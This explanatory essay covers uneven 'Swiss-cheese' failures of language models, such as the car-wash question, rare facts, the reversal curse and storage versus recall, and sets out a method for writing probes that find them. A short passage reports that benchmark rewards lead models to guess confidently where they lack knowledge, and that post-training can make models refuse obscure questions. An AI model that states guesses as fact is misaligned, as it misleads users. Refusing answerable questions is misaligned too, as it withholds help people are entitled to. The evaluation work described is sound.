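# Swiss-cheese failure modes of language models, and the prompts that find them

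## The Swiss-cheese picture of language model ability

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that produce text in reply to text. Their ability is surprisingly uneven. A model can do work that would take an expert days and then fail on a question that most people would consider very easy. Engineers and economists call this "jagged intelligence". The Swiss-cheese picture describes the same unevenness by comparing a model's ability to a cheese that is mostly solid but has holes that nobody can see from outside.

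The best-known example of 2026 comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who spoke in April at a conference of the investment firm Sequoia. He pointed out that a leading model can rework a program of 100,000 lines or find previously unknown security flaws. But when a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, the same model recommends walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In one transcript of the talk, *Andrej Karpathy: From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), he names the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In the edited version he published himself, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he says only that leading models "may tell you to walk". He did not mention how often he had tried it.

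*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the car wash question to a Mastodon post by a user called Kevin, who got "walk" from Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. In February 2026 the start-up Opper ran the question on 53 models, and Wunderlich reported the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model received the bare question and had to pick "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Forty-two picked "walk", most of them arguing that 50 metres is a short way and walking saves fuel. Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models), 33 were wrong every time, and the other 15 gave a mixture. Opper sells a remedy for this sort of failure, so it has an interest in the result, but it also released the data from every run.

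Some people also get this question wrong. Wunderlich gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose driving, the correct answer. That was better than most of the models did, but well below what he had expected.

It is harder to establish whether current models still fail. Opper has since put the question to other groups of models, and in one undated poll, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes went to walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a systematic test of the models of mid-2026. It uses 1,145 questions written on the same plan. Each asks for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and includes numbers that could lead a model to calculate an answer. A good answer points out the obstacle and offers no plan. Of the 12 models tested,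 Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. These figures do not estimate how often users meet such failures, because Wu and colleagues selected questions on which a strong model had failed. Nobody seems to have published results for the car-wash question itself on the models released in autumn 2026.

### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that goes into the model: the user's question, the conversation so far, and any instructions a company has placed before them. The model handles this text as tokens, which are short chunks of text no longer than a word. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens (Karpathy, 2025, *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*). For any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text,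 and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

An answer is therefore one sample of the many that the same prompt could have produced. If "drive" and "walk" are both reasonably likely, two people who type the same prompt can get opposite advice, each fluent and with reasons given.

The probabilities come from training, which has two phases. In pretraining, the model receives passages from a very large collection of text and predicts each next token. After each prediction, a separate program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Karpathy's example is Fineweb, a collection that the company Hugging Face assembled from public web pages and that holds about 15 trillion tokens after heavy filtering. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one using example conversations,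 people's choices between rival answers, and practice on problems, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result and reward success.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

The car-wash question is a *probe*, a prompt written to test one stated expectation, with the acceptable answer fixed in advance. When a model replies "walk", the prompt is a *failure case*, a prompt to which the model gives a wrong or unacceptable answer. One failure case reveals little about why it happened. If the same model also works out a schedule for carrying water in the slotted spoon, the two cases may belong to a *failure mode*, a recurring pattern of failure cases that share a cause. Wu and colleagues propose a cause they call salience bias, in which the numbers in the prompt lead the model to calculate, and its answer leaves out a condition that the prompt never states.

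A *hole* is a failure mode surrounded by similar prompts that the model handles well, so users get no warning of it. If the car wash were a coffee shop 100 metres away, "walk" would be good advice. A user who had just received that advice would have no reason to distrust the model's next answer, given in the same confident tone.

A *coverage gap*, by contrast, is a fact, skill or kind of text that is missing from the training data or rare in it. In Karpathy's example, a company filters all the Spanish out of its data, and the model is poor at Spanish as a result. That weakness would hardly be a hole, since anyone who wrote to the model in Spanish would notice it within a sentence or two. Other coverage gaps can cause holes, but holes can also have other causes.

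The car wash hole seems to have another cause, since trillions of tokens of text are unlikely to have left out the fact that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. When Wu and colleagues asked models that had failed their questions about the obstacle again, without the surrounding task, the models could often supply the missing common sense. But this check covered only answers that had mentioned the obstacle and then gone ahead with the plan anyway, which GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did on 44% of the questions. It is not very surprising that the models had the knowledge in those cases, and the check is weaker evidence about answers that never mentioned the obstacle.

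*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models favoured walking as the distance grew, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car-wash curve would be flat, but no model's was. In all seven, the car-wash curve had the same shape as the coffee-shop curve and lay lower by a roughly constant amount. So the need to bring the car does push these models toward driving, but they weigh it against the distance, and at 100 metres the distance outweighed it in six of the seven. Hiding the distance moved every model toward the right answer.

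### Where the picture comes from

The idea is older than the Swiss-cheese metaphor. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with management consultants. They called the frontier jagged because AI does some tasks easily while others that seem about as difficult are beyond its abilities. Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work on tasks inside the frontier. On a task the researchers had chosen to be outside it, those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without.

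Karpathy's phrase dates from July 2024. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces his exchange with Mollick. Karpathy wrote that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems and still "struggle with some very dumb problems". His example was from two days earlier, when a model had wrongly answered which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper. Karpathy agreed that it was the same thing and wondered whether he had come across it before.

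In his February 2025 talk, a three-hour introduction to language models for a general audience, Karpathy compared their abilities to Swiss cheese. The holes represent failures on tasks surrounded by others that the models do well, whereas a jagged frontier implies that tasks well inside it are safe. Swiss cheese fits the car wash example better, because practical advice on short errands is far from the edge of what these models can do.

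People have gaps in their abilities too, but a model's are harder to foresee. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, quotes Karpathy as saying in 2024 that human knowledge and problem-solving abilities "are all highly correlated" and grow together from birth to adulthood. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that one skill can often predict ability at similar skills in people, but not in AI. She attributes this to how each learns. A language model starts by predicting the next word of text that people wrote, while a child is curious, has a body, intervenes in the world to see what happens and cares about the outcome. Mitchell concludes that whatever internal picture of the world a model has formed, it is not like ours. One of her examples is a sum about picking kiwis over three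 days, to which researchers at Apple added the remark that five of the kiwis were rather small. The remark doesn't change the answer, but every model in their 2025 study did substantially worse on problems with additions of this kind.

Mitchell's account is persuasive as a description but incomplete as an explanation. She shows that people and models learn differently, but not why learning with a body should make skills go together, and she offers examples where a measured correlation would be stronger evidence. Karpathy now puts more weight on what companies choose to train for, which may be a rival explanation or just the other half of hers. Holes should keep appearing if the trouble lies in learning from text, but companies can close them if it lies in what they train for. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have indeed gone.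 So far, old holes have closed and new ones have appeared. Models stopped miscounting the letters in "strawberry", but later failed the car wash question.

The Swiss-cheese picture of language models is easy to confuse with a much older one that is better known outside computing. The British psychologist James Reason used the image to explain accidents in hospitals, aircraft and power stations. In his model, each slice of cheese is a layer of defence. For example, a doctor checks a prescription, then a pharmacist does, then a nurse. The holes are weaknesses in each layer, and harm occurs when they line up. In the language-model picture, the cheese is the ability itself, with no layers, so a single hole is enough to cause a wrong answer.

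Reason's version does become relevant when a second model checks the first. The checker adds a slice, but it helps only where its holes differ from the first model's, and different models can share the same hole. On the car-wash question, 33 of the 53 models Opper tested, from many different companies, gave the same wrong answer all ten times.

### Holes that move

Reason conceded that the holes in his slices, unlike those in a real cheese, keep opening, closing and shifting. Language model failures can also change. Some are stable, and the six models that failed in *The Model Says Walk* preferred walking on all six phrasings of the question. But a failure can also appear or disappear depending on the wording around the question, random sampling and the version of the model.

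Changing the instructions can take a model from always right to always wrong. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 twenty times under each of three sets of instructions. With only a short reasoning template called STAR, the model recommended driving 20 times out of 20, and then 100 out of 100 in a repeat. With the same template inside the longer instructions of a working product, it recommended driving 6 times out of 20 in one version and never in the other. These results count against Wunderlich's reading of Opper's table, in which ten failures in ten runs mean that the right answer "isn't accessible" to the model. Results also varied between tests for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which did best in *The Model Says Walk*, preferring driving on all six phrasings, but had been right in only one of Opper's ten runs. The two tests differed in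 distance, phrasing and scoring, any of which might account for the gap.

A model can answer the same question differently each time because its answers are sampled. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got Opper's question right four times in ten. Its reasoning in one correct run was that the car has to be at the car wash, while a wrong run relied on the fact that walking 50 metres takes less than a minute. Of the eleven models that passed when Opper asked once, only five passed every time when it asked ten more times. One correct answer therefore doesn't rule out a hole.

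Newer versions of a model are not reliably better. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right in seven runs of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. People who say "ChatGPT" also don't always mean the same model. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes Karpathy's complaint in 2026 that people who judged AI by OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, were talking past people who paid for its best programming model. So a report of a hole is of little use unless it gives the model's name and the date.

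A hole can also close without any improvement in the model's reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web before it answers, was right in four of Opper's ten runs in February, but its reason for driving was that walking burns calories and growing food causes emissions. In a later poll by Opper, the same product chose driving and correctly explained that the car has to be there. Its answer also included the figure that 71.5% of people choose driving, which comes from Opper's own test and suggests that the search had found the published results.

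## Missing training data and other causes of wrong answers

When a model gets a fact wrong, people usually suspect first that the fact was missing from the training data or rare in it. Studies from 2022 and 2023 supported this explanation. In 2026, however, researchers at Google found that leading models had stored nearly all of a large set of Wikipedia facts but still failed to retrieve many of them. Other errors, like the car-wash one, don't seem to come from missing facts. Adding data repairs only the errors caused by missing or rare facts.

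### Rare facts

Each adjustment during pretraining is small. A fact that appears in thousands of documents pushes the model's internal numbers the same way thousands of times, but if a fact appears in only two, the adjustments for everything else may undo most of its effect. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, their survey of research on rare knowledge, that the training goal also offers a shortcut. It rewards the model for making the next token probable, whether or not the sentence is true. In a passage about an obscure person, the model can do quite well by favouring whatever words usually come next in such passages. When a user later asks about that person, the model fluently answers with those usual words.

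A model can learn a fact in pretraining and still fail to give it in an answer. The software that samples tokens often discards the least probable ones to keep the text coherent, and when the fact is rare, these may include the right name.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. For each of thousands of questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. If the question was which city Dante was born in, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They then tested models whose training data was public. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned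 both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is fairly convincing evidence that the documents caused the correct answers, although the document counts were rough. When the researchers read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

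Badhe and colleagues sort rare knowledge into four kinds: languages and dialects, cultures with little presence online, specialist fields, and periods that the training data covers badly, including everything after it ends. Some of these weaknesses are obvious to the user, but others are holes in abilities that a model otherwise seems to have. For example, the survey cites work in which models often failed reasoning tasks in African American English that they reliably solved in standardized English. It also reports that models do worse on messages in Indian languages typed in Latin letters, even when they appear to have correctly identified what the sender wanted.

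### Ten thousand birthdays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that links false statements to facts seen only once in training. It uses birthdays as an example because nothing else about a person reveals the date.

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 9,999 don't give that person's birthday. If the 10,000 statements are a random sample from a larger body of text, such as obituaries and profiles, then about 20% of further statements from that body should be about people whose birthdays are not in the training data. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and statisticians use it to judge how much of a population a sample has missed.

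Suppose the model imitates that larger body of text well. About 20% of the birthdays it states will then belong to people outside its data. It can only guess these, and a guess among 365 dates is wrong 364 times in 365. So just under 2,000 of every 10,000 birthdays it states should be false.

The model may well answer correctly about the 2,000 people it saw only once. Their number matters because it estimates how many people the model never saw. The 10,000 are statements, not people. If the data covered 10,000 people, with 2,000 mentioned once and the other 8,000 mentioned ten times each, there would be 82,000 statements and the estimate would fall to about 2.4%.

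The theorem gives a lower limit on the error rate:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once (0.2), E is the number of possible wrong answers (364), N is the number of statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model, in this sense, gives its more confident statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. With N = 10,000, the third term is about 0.90, which puts the lower limit on the error rate well below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this example. The limit approaches 20% with much more data. If the share of once-seen facts stays at 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million statements and about 18% with 100 million.

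The argument also depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary. Each answer is random and independent of the others, so no pattern helps the model guess.
- The questions come from the same source as the training statements, in the same proportions.
- The training data contains no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors, not fewer, where these two assumptions fail.
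- The model is calibrated, and so δ is small.

The assumption about patterns can be loosened somewhat. An earlier version of the theory, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, also covers cases where some unseen statements are likelier to be true than others, up to a fixed factor. The calibration assumption is a bigger problem. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce calibration, but they also show that post-training can undo it, as it did for GPT-4. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate human text poorly. So the theorem describes a model fresh from pretraining, and it doesn't prove that the assistants people use must make things up.

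Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They found a similar relationship in four small neural language models trained on invented biographies. In one of these, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40% but worsened calibration. This fits the theory, although the researchers who proposed the theory also reviewed the paper, and none of the models is close to a commercial assistant.

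The theory also implies that some errors have another cause. Kalai's earlier paper with Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), points out that the titles of published articles mostly appear many times in training data, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. When a model does make up a reference to a well-known article, the cause is probably not that the information appeared only once in training.

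### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also learn a fact from many documents and still fail to answer a question that asks for it in the reverse direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with invented celebrities, whom no model could have read about before. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", in which the name always came first. When the researchers then gave the models the description and prompted them for the name, the models gave the right name no more probability than random words.

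Next-token training offers a simple explanation for the reversal curse. Each adjustment makes later words more probable after earlier ones, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns this way, with GLM, whose training involves filling in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens, because most facts appear only rarely however much text one collects, and a rare fact may never appear in the other order. The paper's remedy is to train on each text backwards as well as forwards, while keeping names intact. The reversal curse is therefore partly a coverage gap, but an odd one, because any human reader could work out the missing sentence from the one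 the data contains.

### Correct answers that are improbable as text

Some holes appear even though the model has the required skill. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system built to predict internet text should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a natural sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. It decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

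GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a 30-letter string, but it also answered 30 for a 29-letter string. This error illustrates how a model can favor a more common answer, since 30 appears much more often than 29 in ordinary text.

Language models can also give wrong answers when a task is rare. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also correctly decoded a message written in a cipher popular on the internet, which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. When the same message was written with a shift of 12 places, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

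Missing training data could explain the errors in the arithmetic and the 12-place cipher, since few documents demonstrate either. The counting error and the reversed word lists are harder to explain that way, because the model could do the task and failed only when the answer was an unusual string. Users are unlikely to notice such errors because the wrong answer tends to look more natural than the right one.

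These results all come from 2023 models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) applies the same approach to OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained specifically to reason before answering. It reports that o1 did substantially better on many of the tasks but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways.

### Facts that models store but fail to retrieve

A wrong answer about a rare fact looks the same whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to separate facts the model never stored ("empty shelves") from recall failures ("lost keys"). In their example, a model might fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk, but still name the club correctly when asked where Oasis first played.

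The researchers, most of them at Google, started from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out facts that a reader couldn't easily guess and that wouldn't change over time, and to write questions about them. After strict filtering they had 2,150 facts, each with ten questions:

- Two questions tested storage. The model received the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appeared, typically about 100 words, and had to continue it or answer a question about the missing fact.
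- Four tested recall without that text. Two ran in the same direction as the article and two ran in reverse, with a different wording each time.
- Four were multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Each of 13 models answered every question eight times with "thinking" (intermediate reasoning before the answer) and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million responses. The models were Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5 in their Pro and Flash versions, GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, and four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses, and in a check, GPT-5 agreed with 98.2% of those grades.

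A model passed a question if it got more than half of its gradable answers right. A fact counted as *stored* if the model passed either of the two storage questions without thinking, and as *known* only if the model passed all four recall questions.

By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. Even for GPT-5.2, recall failures made up more than 70% of the errors. Among the Gemma models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion), and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

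Recall failed more often for rare facts and for questions asked in reverse. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question ran in the original direction and 74% when it ran in reverse.

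This disadvantage disappeared in the multiple-choice versions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is mostly a problem of retrieval, since a model that had never linked the two names should fail in either format. This doesn't contradict Berglund's experiment with invented celebrities, because a Wikipedia fact may well appear in the other order elsewhere in the training data, while the invented facts never did.

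Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly, but only 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. This is probably the best evidence that failing to recall a fact is different from not having stored it. The questions needed no chain of reasoning, so the extra text seems to have helped the models recall facts they had already stored.

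Some of the headline gap between the 95–98% of facts stored and the 66–74% recalled comes from how the study defines those terms. It counts a fact as stored if the model passes either of two questions, but as recalled only if it passes all four of another set. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would appear to store 99% of the facts and recall only 66%, although it was equally good at both kinds of question. The scoring also distorts differences between groups. If a model passed 96% of questions about popular facts and 89% of questions about rare ones, the gap would be about 22 points in recall and only one point in storage. The questions in the study weren't independent, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

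The choice of Wikipedia also matters, because companies probably take particular care to include it in their training data and its facts tend to be repeated elsewhere. A model that has stored 95% of them may still have stored very little about a small town's planning rules or a person mentioned only in an obituary. The birthday argument is about facts of that kind, so the two results are compatible.

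In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, their August summary for Google's research site, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that future gains may come more from making better use of what models have already stored than from bigger models and more data. This seems right for prominent facts. If a leading model of early 2026 gave a wrong answer about something in Wikipedia, it more likely had the fact stored but failed to recall it than lacked it altogether, and rewording or reversing the question may well have brought out the right answer.

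### Tokens, rewards and faulty questions

Some errors come from how text is split into tokens and have little to do with missing or inaccessible facts. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), so the individual letters aren't directly visible to it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counted correctly by first spelling the word out. According to Badhe and colleagues, the software that splits text also favours common English words and breaks words from less common languages into long strings of fragments, which makes them harder to learn.

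Post-training is another possible cause. In The Decoder's summary, Karpathy says that models improve most on tasks whose results a computer can verify, such as programming and mathematics. They have improved more slowly at writing and business advice, which are harder to verify.

This explains why a model might be excellent at programming and mediocre at advice, but it doesn't explain the car-wash error as well. "Drive" is an easy answer to check, so verification can't have been the obstacle. More likely, the training didn't include enough practice on questions like it. That would still be a failure of post-training, but outsiders would find such holes very hard to predict because companies rarely publish what they train on. The Decoder's article also includes no measurements, so Karpathy's account is best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

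Rewards can also encourage a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing a stranger's birthday earns one point in 365 attempts on average, which is still more than admitting ignorance earns. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing the birthday would be a bad strategy. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess confidently because companies train them to do well on these tests. Badhe and colleagues describe an opposite effect, in which post-training makes models hedge or refuse when a question is obscure. Both could happen, depending on what a company rewards, so neither a refusal nor a confident answer proves whether the model has learned the fact.

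Sometimes the question or the answer key is at fault. In one of Kandpal and colleagues' own examples, the accepted answers to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" include Italy, which isn't a city. Another example asks about a New York building designed by "William Van Allan", but the architect of the Chrysler Building spelled his name Van Alen. Their scoring also required an exact match with an accepted answer, so a correct answer in unexpected words could count as wrong. Even careful automatic methods produce many bad questions. Calderon and colleagues began with 5,000 candidate facts and discarded any fact with even one ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable question, which eliminated more than half of them.

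Large collections of training text also contain many false statements, and models sometimes repeat them. The model has then learned the text accurately, and training on more text of the same kind would make the problem worse.

### Right answers that prove little

A correct answer can be as hard to interpret as a wrong one. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored her birthplace, or it may have picked the country that goes with a Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) developed PRISM, a method for separating these possibilities. They worked with GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, which are small and old by current standards.

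PRISM first checks whether the model gives the same answer to several rewordings of a question. If it doesn't, the answer counts as guesswork. It then looks for shortcuts, such as a name that suggests a nationality or an answer that shares words with the question. PRISM also includes questions about people with computer-generated names. No model could have stored where these people were born, so any consistent answer about them had to come from a shortcut.

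A later analysis found that GPT-2 XL had probably relied on a shortcut for 510 (about 42%) of the 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to it because it completed them correctly. The share could be quite different for current models, but testers face the same problem. A model that infers birthplaces from names will do well on a list of famous Swedes but say that an American called Lindgren was born in Stockholm. The correct answers about Swedes give the tester no reason to expect that error.

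A model that recites a passage word for word may not have been trained on an exact copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training models from scratch, most of them on the scale of GPT-2. They found 50-token passages that a model could finish exactly when given the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model on what remained. The new model could still finish about 40% of the passages.

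When the researchers looked up deleted passages that the models could still complete, they found that near-copies of every one had escaped deletion from the original data, so the models had not worked out the missing text by reasoning. After the researchers also removed any stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model could finish only about 1% of the passages, and many of those followed simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

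But near-copies can be very hard to recognize. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that existing models could hardly have seen and trained those models further on scrambled versions. Even a model with half a billion parameters could produce the original text after training on versions with about half the tokens replaced by random ones. So if a model recites a passage perfectly, its training data contained the information in some form, but not necessarily the passage itself.

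### Telling the causes apart

After a model fails a probe, such as the Oasis question, a few follow-up questions can narrow down the cause. Before asking them, the tester should confirm the correct answer in an independent source and check that no other answer fits. Switching off web search also helps, because otherwise a correct answer may come from a page the model has just read.

1. *Offer choices.* Ask which of four bands first played at the Boardwalk: Oasis, The Smiths, The Stone Roses or Happy Mondays. All four come from Manchester, so the city doesn't give the answer away, although Oasis is still the most famous. Shuffle the order and ask several times. If the model now reliably picks Oasis, it has probably stored the link and failed to retrieve it.
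2. *Reverse the question.* Ask where Oasis played their first gig. If the model names the Boardwalk, the fact is there and the failure depends on direction.
3. *Allow more reasoning.* Turn on the model's thinking mode, or ask it to write down what it associates with the club before it answers. In the Google study, thinking rescued stored facts at least twice as often as facts the model had not stored, so success here points to a recall failure. It also helps with letters and tokens, because the model can spell a word out.
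4. *Supply the fact.* State in the prompt that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, then ask a question that depends on it. A correct answer means that the fact was what the model needed, although it doesn't reveal whether the fact was missing or merely out of reach. If the model still fails, the trouble lies in how it uses information. For the car-wash question, one would add that the car has to be at the car wash.
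5. *Count mentions.* If the model's training data is public, search it for documents that contain both Oasis and the Boardwalk.

The first four steps can't prove that a fact is missing. Gwern Branwen wrote of GPT-3 in 2020 that sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A model might fail a hundred prompts and succeed on the next because that one resembles the text it learned from. Calderon and colleagues therefore used the original Wikipedia passage to test whether a fact was stored. A tester can do something similar by pasting in the lines that lead up to the fact and asking the model to continue. PRISM complicates the claim that sampling can show the presence of knowledge, since a correct answer may be a lucky guess or a shortcut. To check for this, it helps to ask the same question about a similar case where the obvious guess would be wrong.

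Counting mentions in the training data gives more direct evidence of a coverage gap, but the counts can be inaccurate. Searching for the exact sentence misses near-copies, as Liu and colleagues found, and searching for two names finds many documents that mention both without stating the fact. Most commercial models can't be checked this way because their makers don't publish the training data. A public collection may serve as a rough substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared five of them and found that facts with many mentions in one usually had many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If a fact hardly appears in any of them, a coverage gap is a reasonable guess for a closed model too.

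## How to write prompts that find gaps

To find a model's failures, it helps to start with a question users will ask, work out the right answer before the model replies, and then vary the question in small steps. This works better than casual conversation, because a tester who chats with a model about dates, for example, will mostly ask about ordinary dates, get correct answers and stop.

Suppose a company is building an assistant that calculates dates. Staff and customers will ask it when an invoice is due, when a notice period ends or how many days there are between two events. Dates make a good example because anyone can check the answers with a calendar. The assistant and all its answers below are made up.

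### A working method

A tester can start by listing what users will ask. Customer support emails and the people who do the work today are better sources than the tester's imagination. For each kind of question, the tester can then note what could vary: month length, leap years, date formats, working days, and the calendar itself. The list should also include questions that users shouldn't ask but will, such as one that leaves out the starting date.

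The tester should write down the acceptable answer to each probe before running it. Without one to compare against, it is easy to accept a wrong reply because its working looks neat. For example, the answer to "What date is 30 days after 31 January 2027?" is 2 March, because February has 28 days that year. The tester should get this answer from a calendar or a few lines of code, not from another language model, which may have the same gap. It also helps to decide in advance how to score a refusal or a reply that offers two dates.

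Writing the answer first often exposes a fault in the question. For example, the answer to "How many days is it from 27 February to 1 March 2100?" is two, because 2100 is not a leap year (a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400). But someone who counts both end dates will say three, and so will someone who wrongly believes that 2100 has a 29 February. If the assistant says three, the tester can't tell whether it made a mistake or counted differently. Asking "How many days after 27 February 2100 is 1 March 2100?" removes the ambiguity.

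The tester should change only one thing between probes. If the year, format and wording all change together and the answer goes wrong, the tester learns very little about why. The instructions around the question also matter, as they did for the car wash, so the tester should run the probes inside the finished product as well as on the bare model. If the product lets the model run code, the tester should leave code execution on, because users will have it.

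Each probe needs several runs, each in a new conversation. Five runs will nearly always reveal a failure that happens half the time, but will usually miss one that happens one time in twenty. A claim about reliability needs far more runs. The record should include the full answers, the model's exact name, its settings and the date.

When a model fails a probe, the tester writes neighbours, which are prompts that differ from the probe in one respect. The tester keeps changing the prompt in each respect until the answers become reliably correct, and then knows roughly where the hole ends.

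### Three types of test from 2020

Much of this method comes from software engineering, where testers often check a program by its inputs and outputs without looking at its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to language software and called the result CheckList. It is a grid. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, typing errors or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test. Many of their examples involve sentiment classifiers, which label a comment as positive, negative or neutral:

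- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers, all aimed at one ability. "I didn't love the food" has to come out as negative.
- An *invariance test* changes something that shouldn't matter and expects the same output. If a tweet complains about a flight to one city, putting in the name of another city should leave the label alone.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should push the output a known way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the label more positive.

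Invariance and directional tests don't require the tester to know the right answer to the original question, so the researchers could use real tweets that nobody had labelled. For minimum functionality tests, they wrote templates, such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", and software filled the slots with every combination of words from prepared lists.

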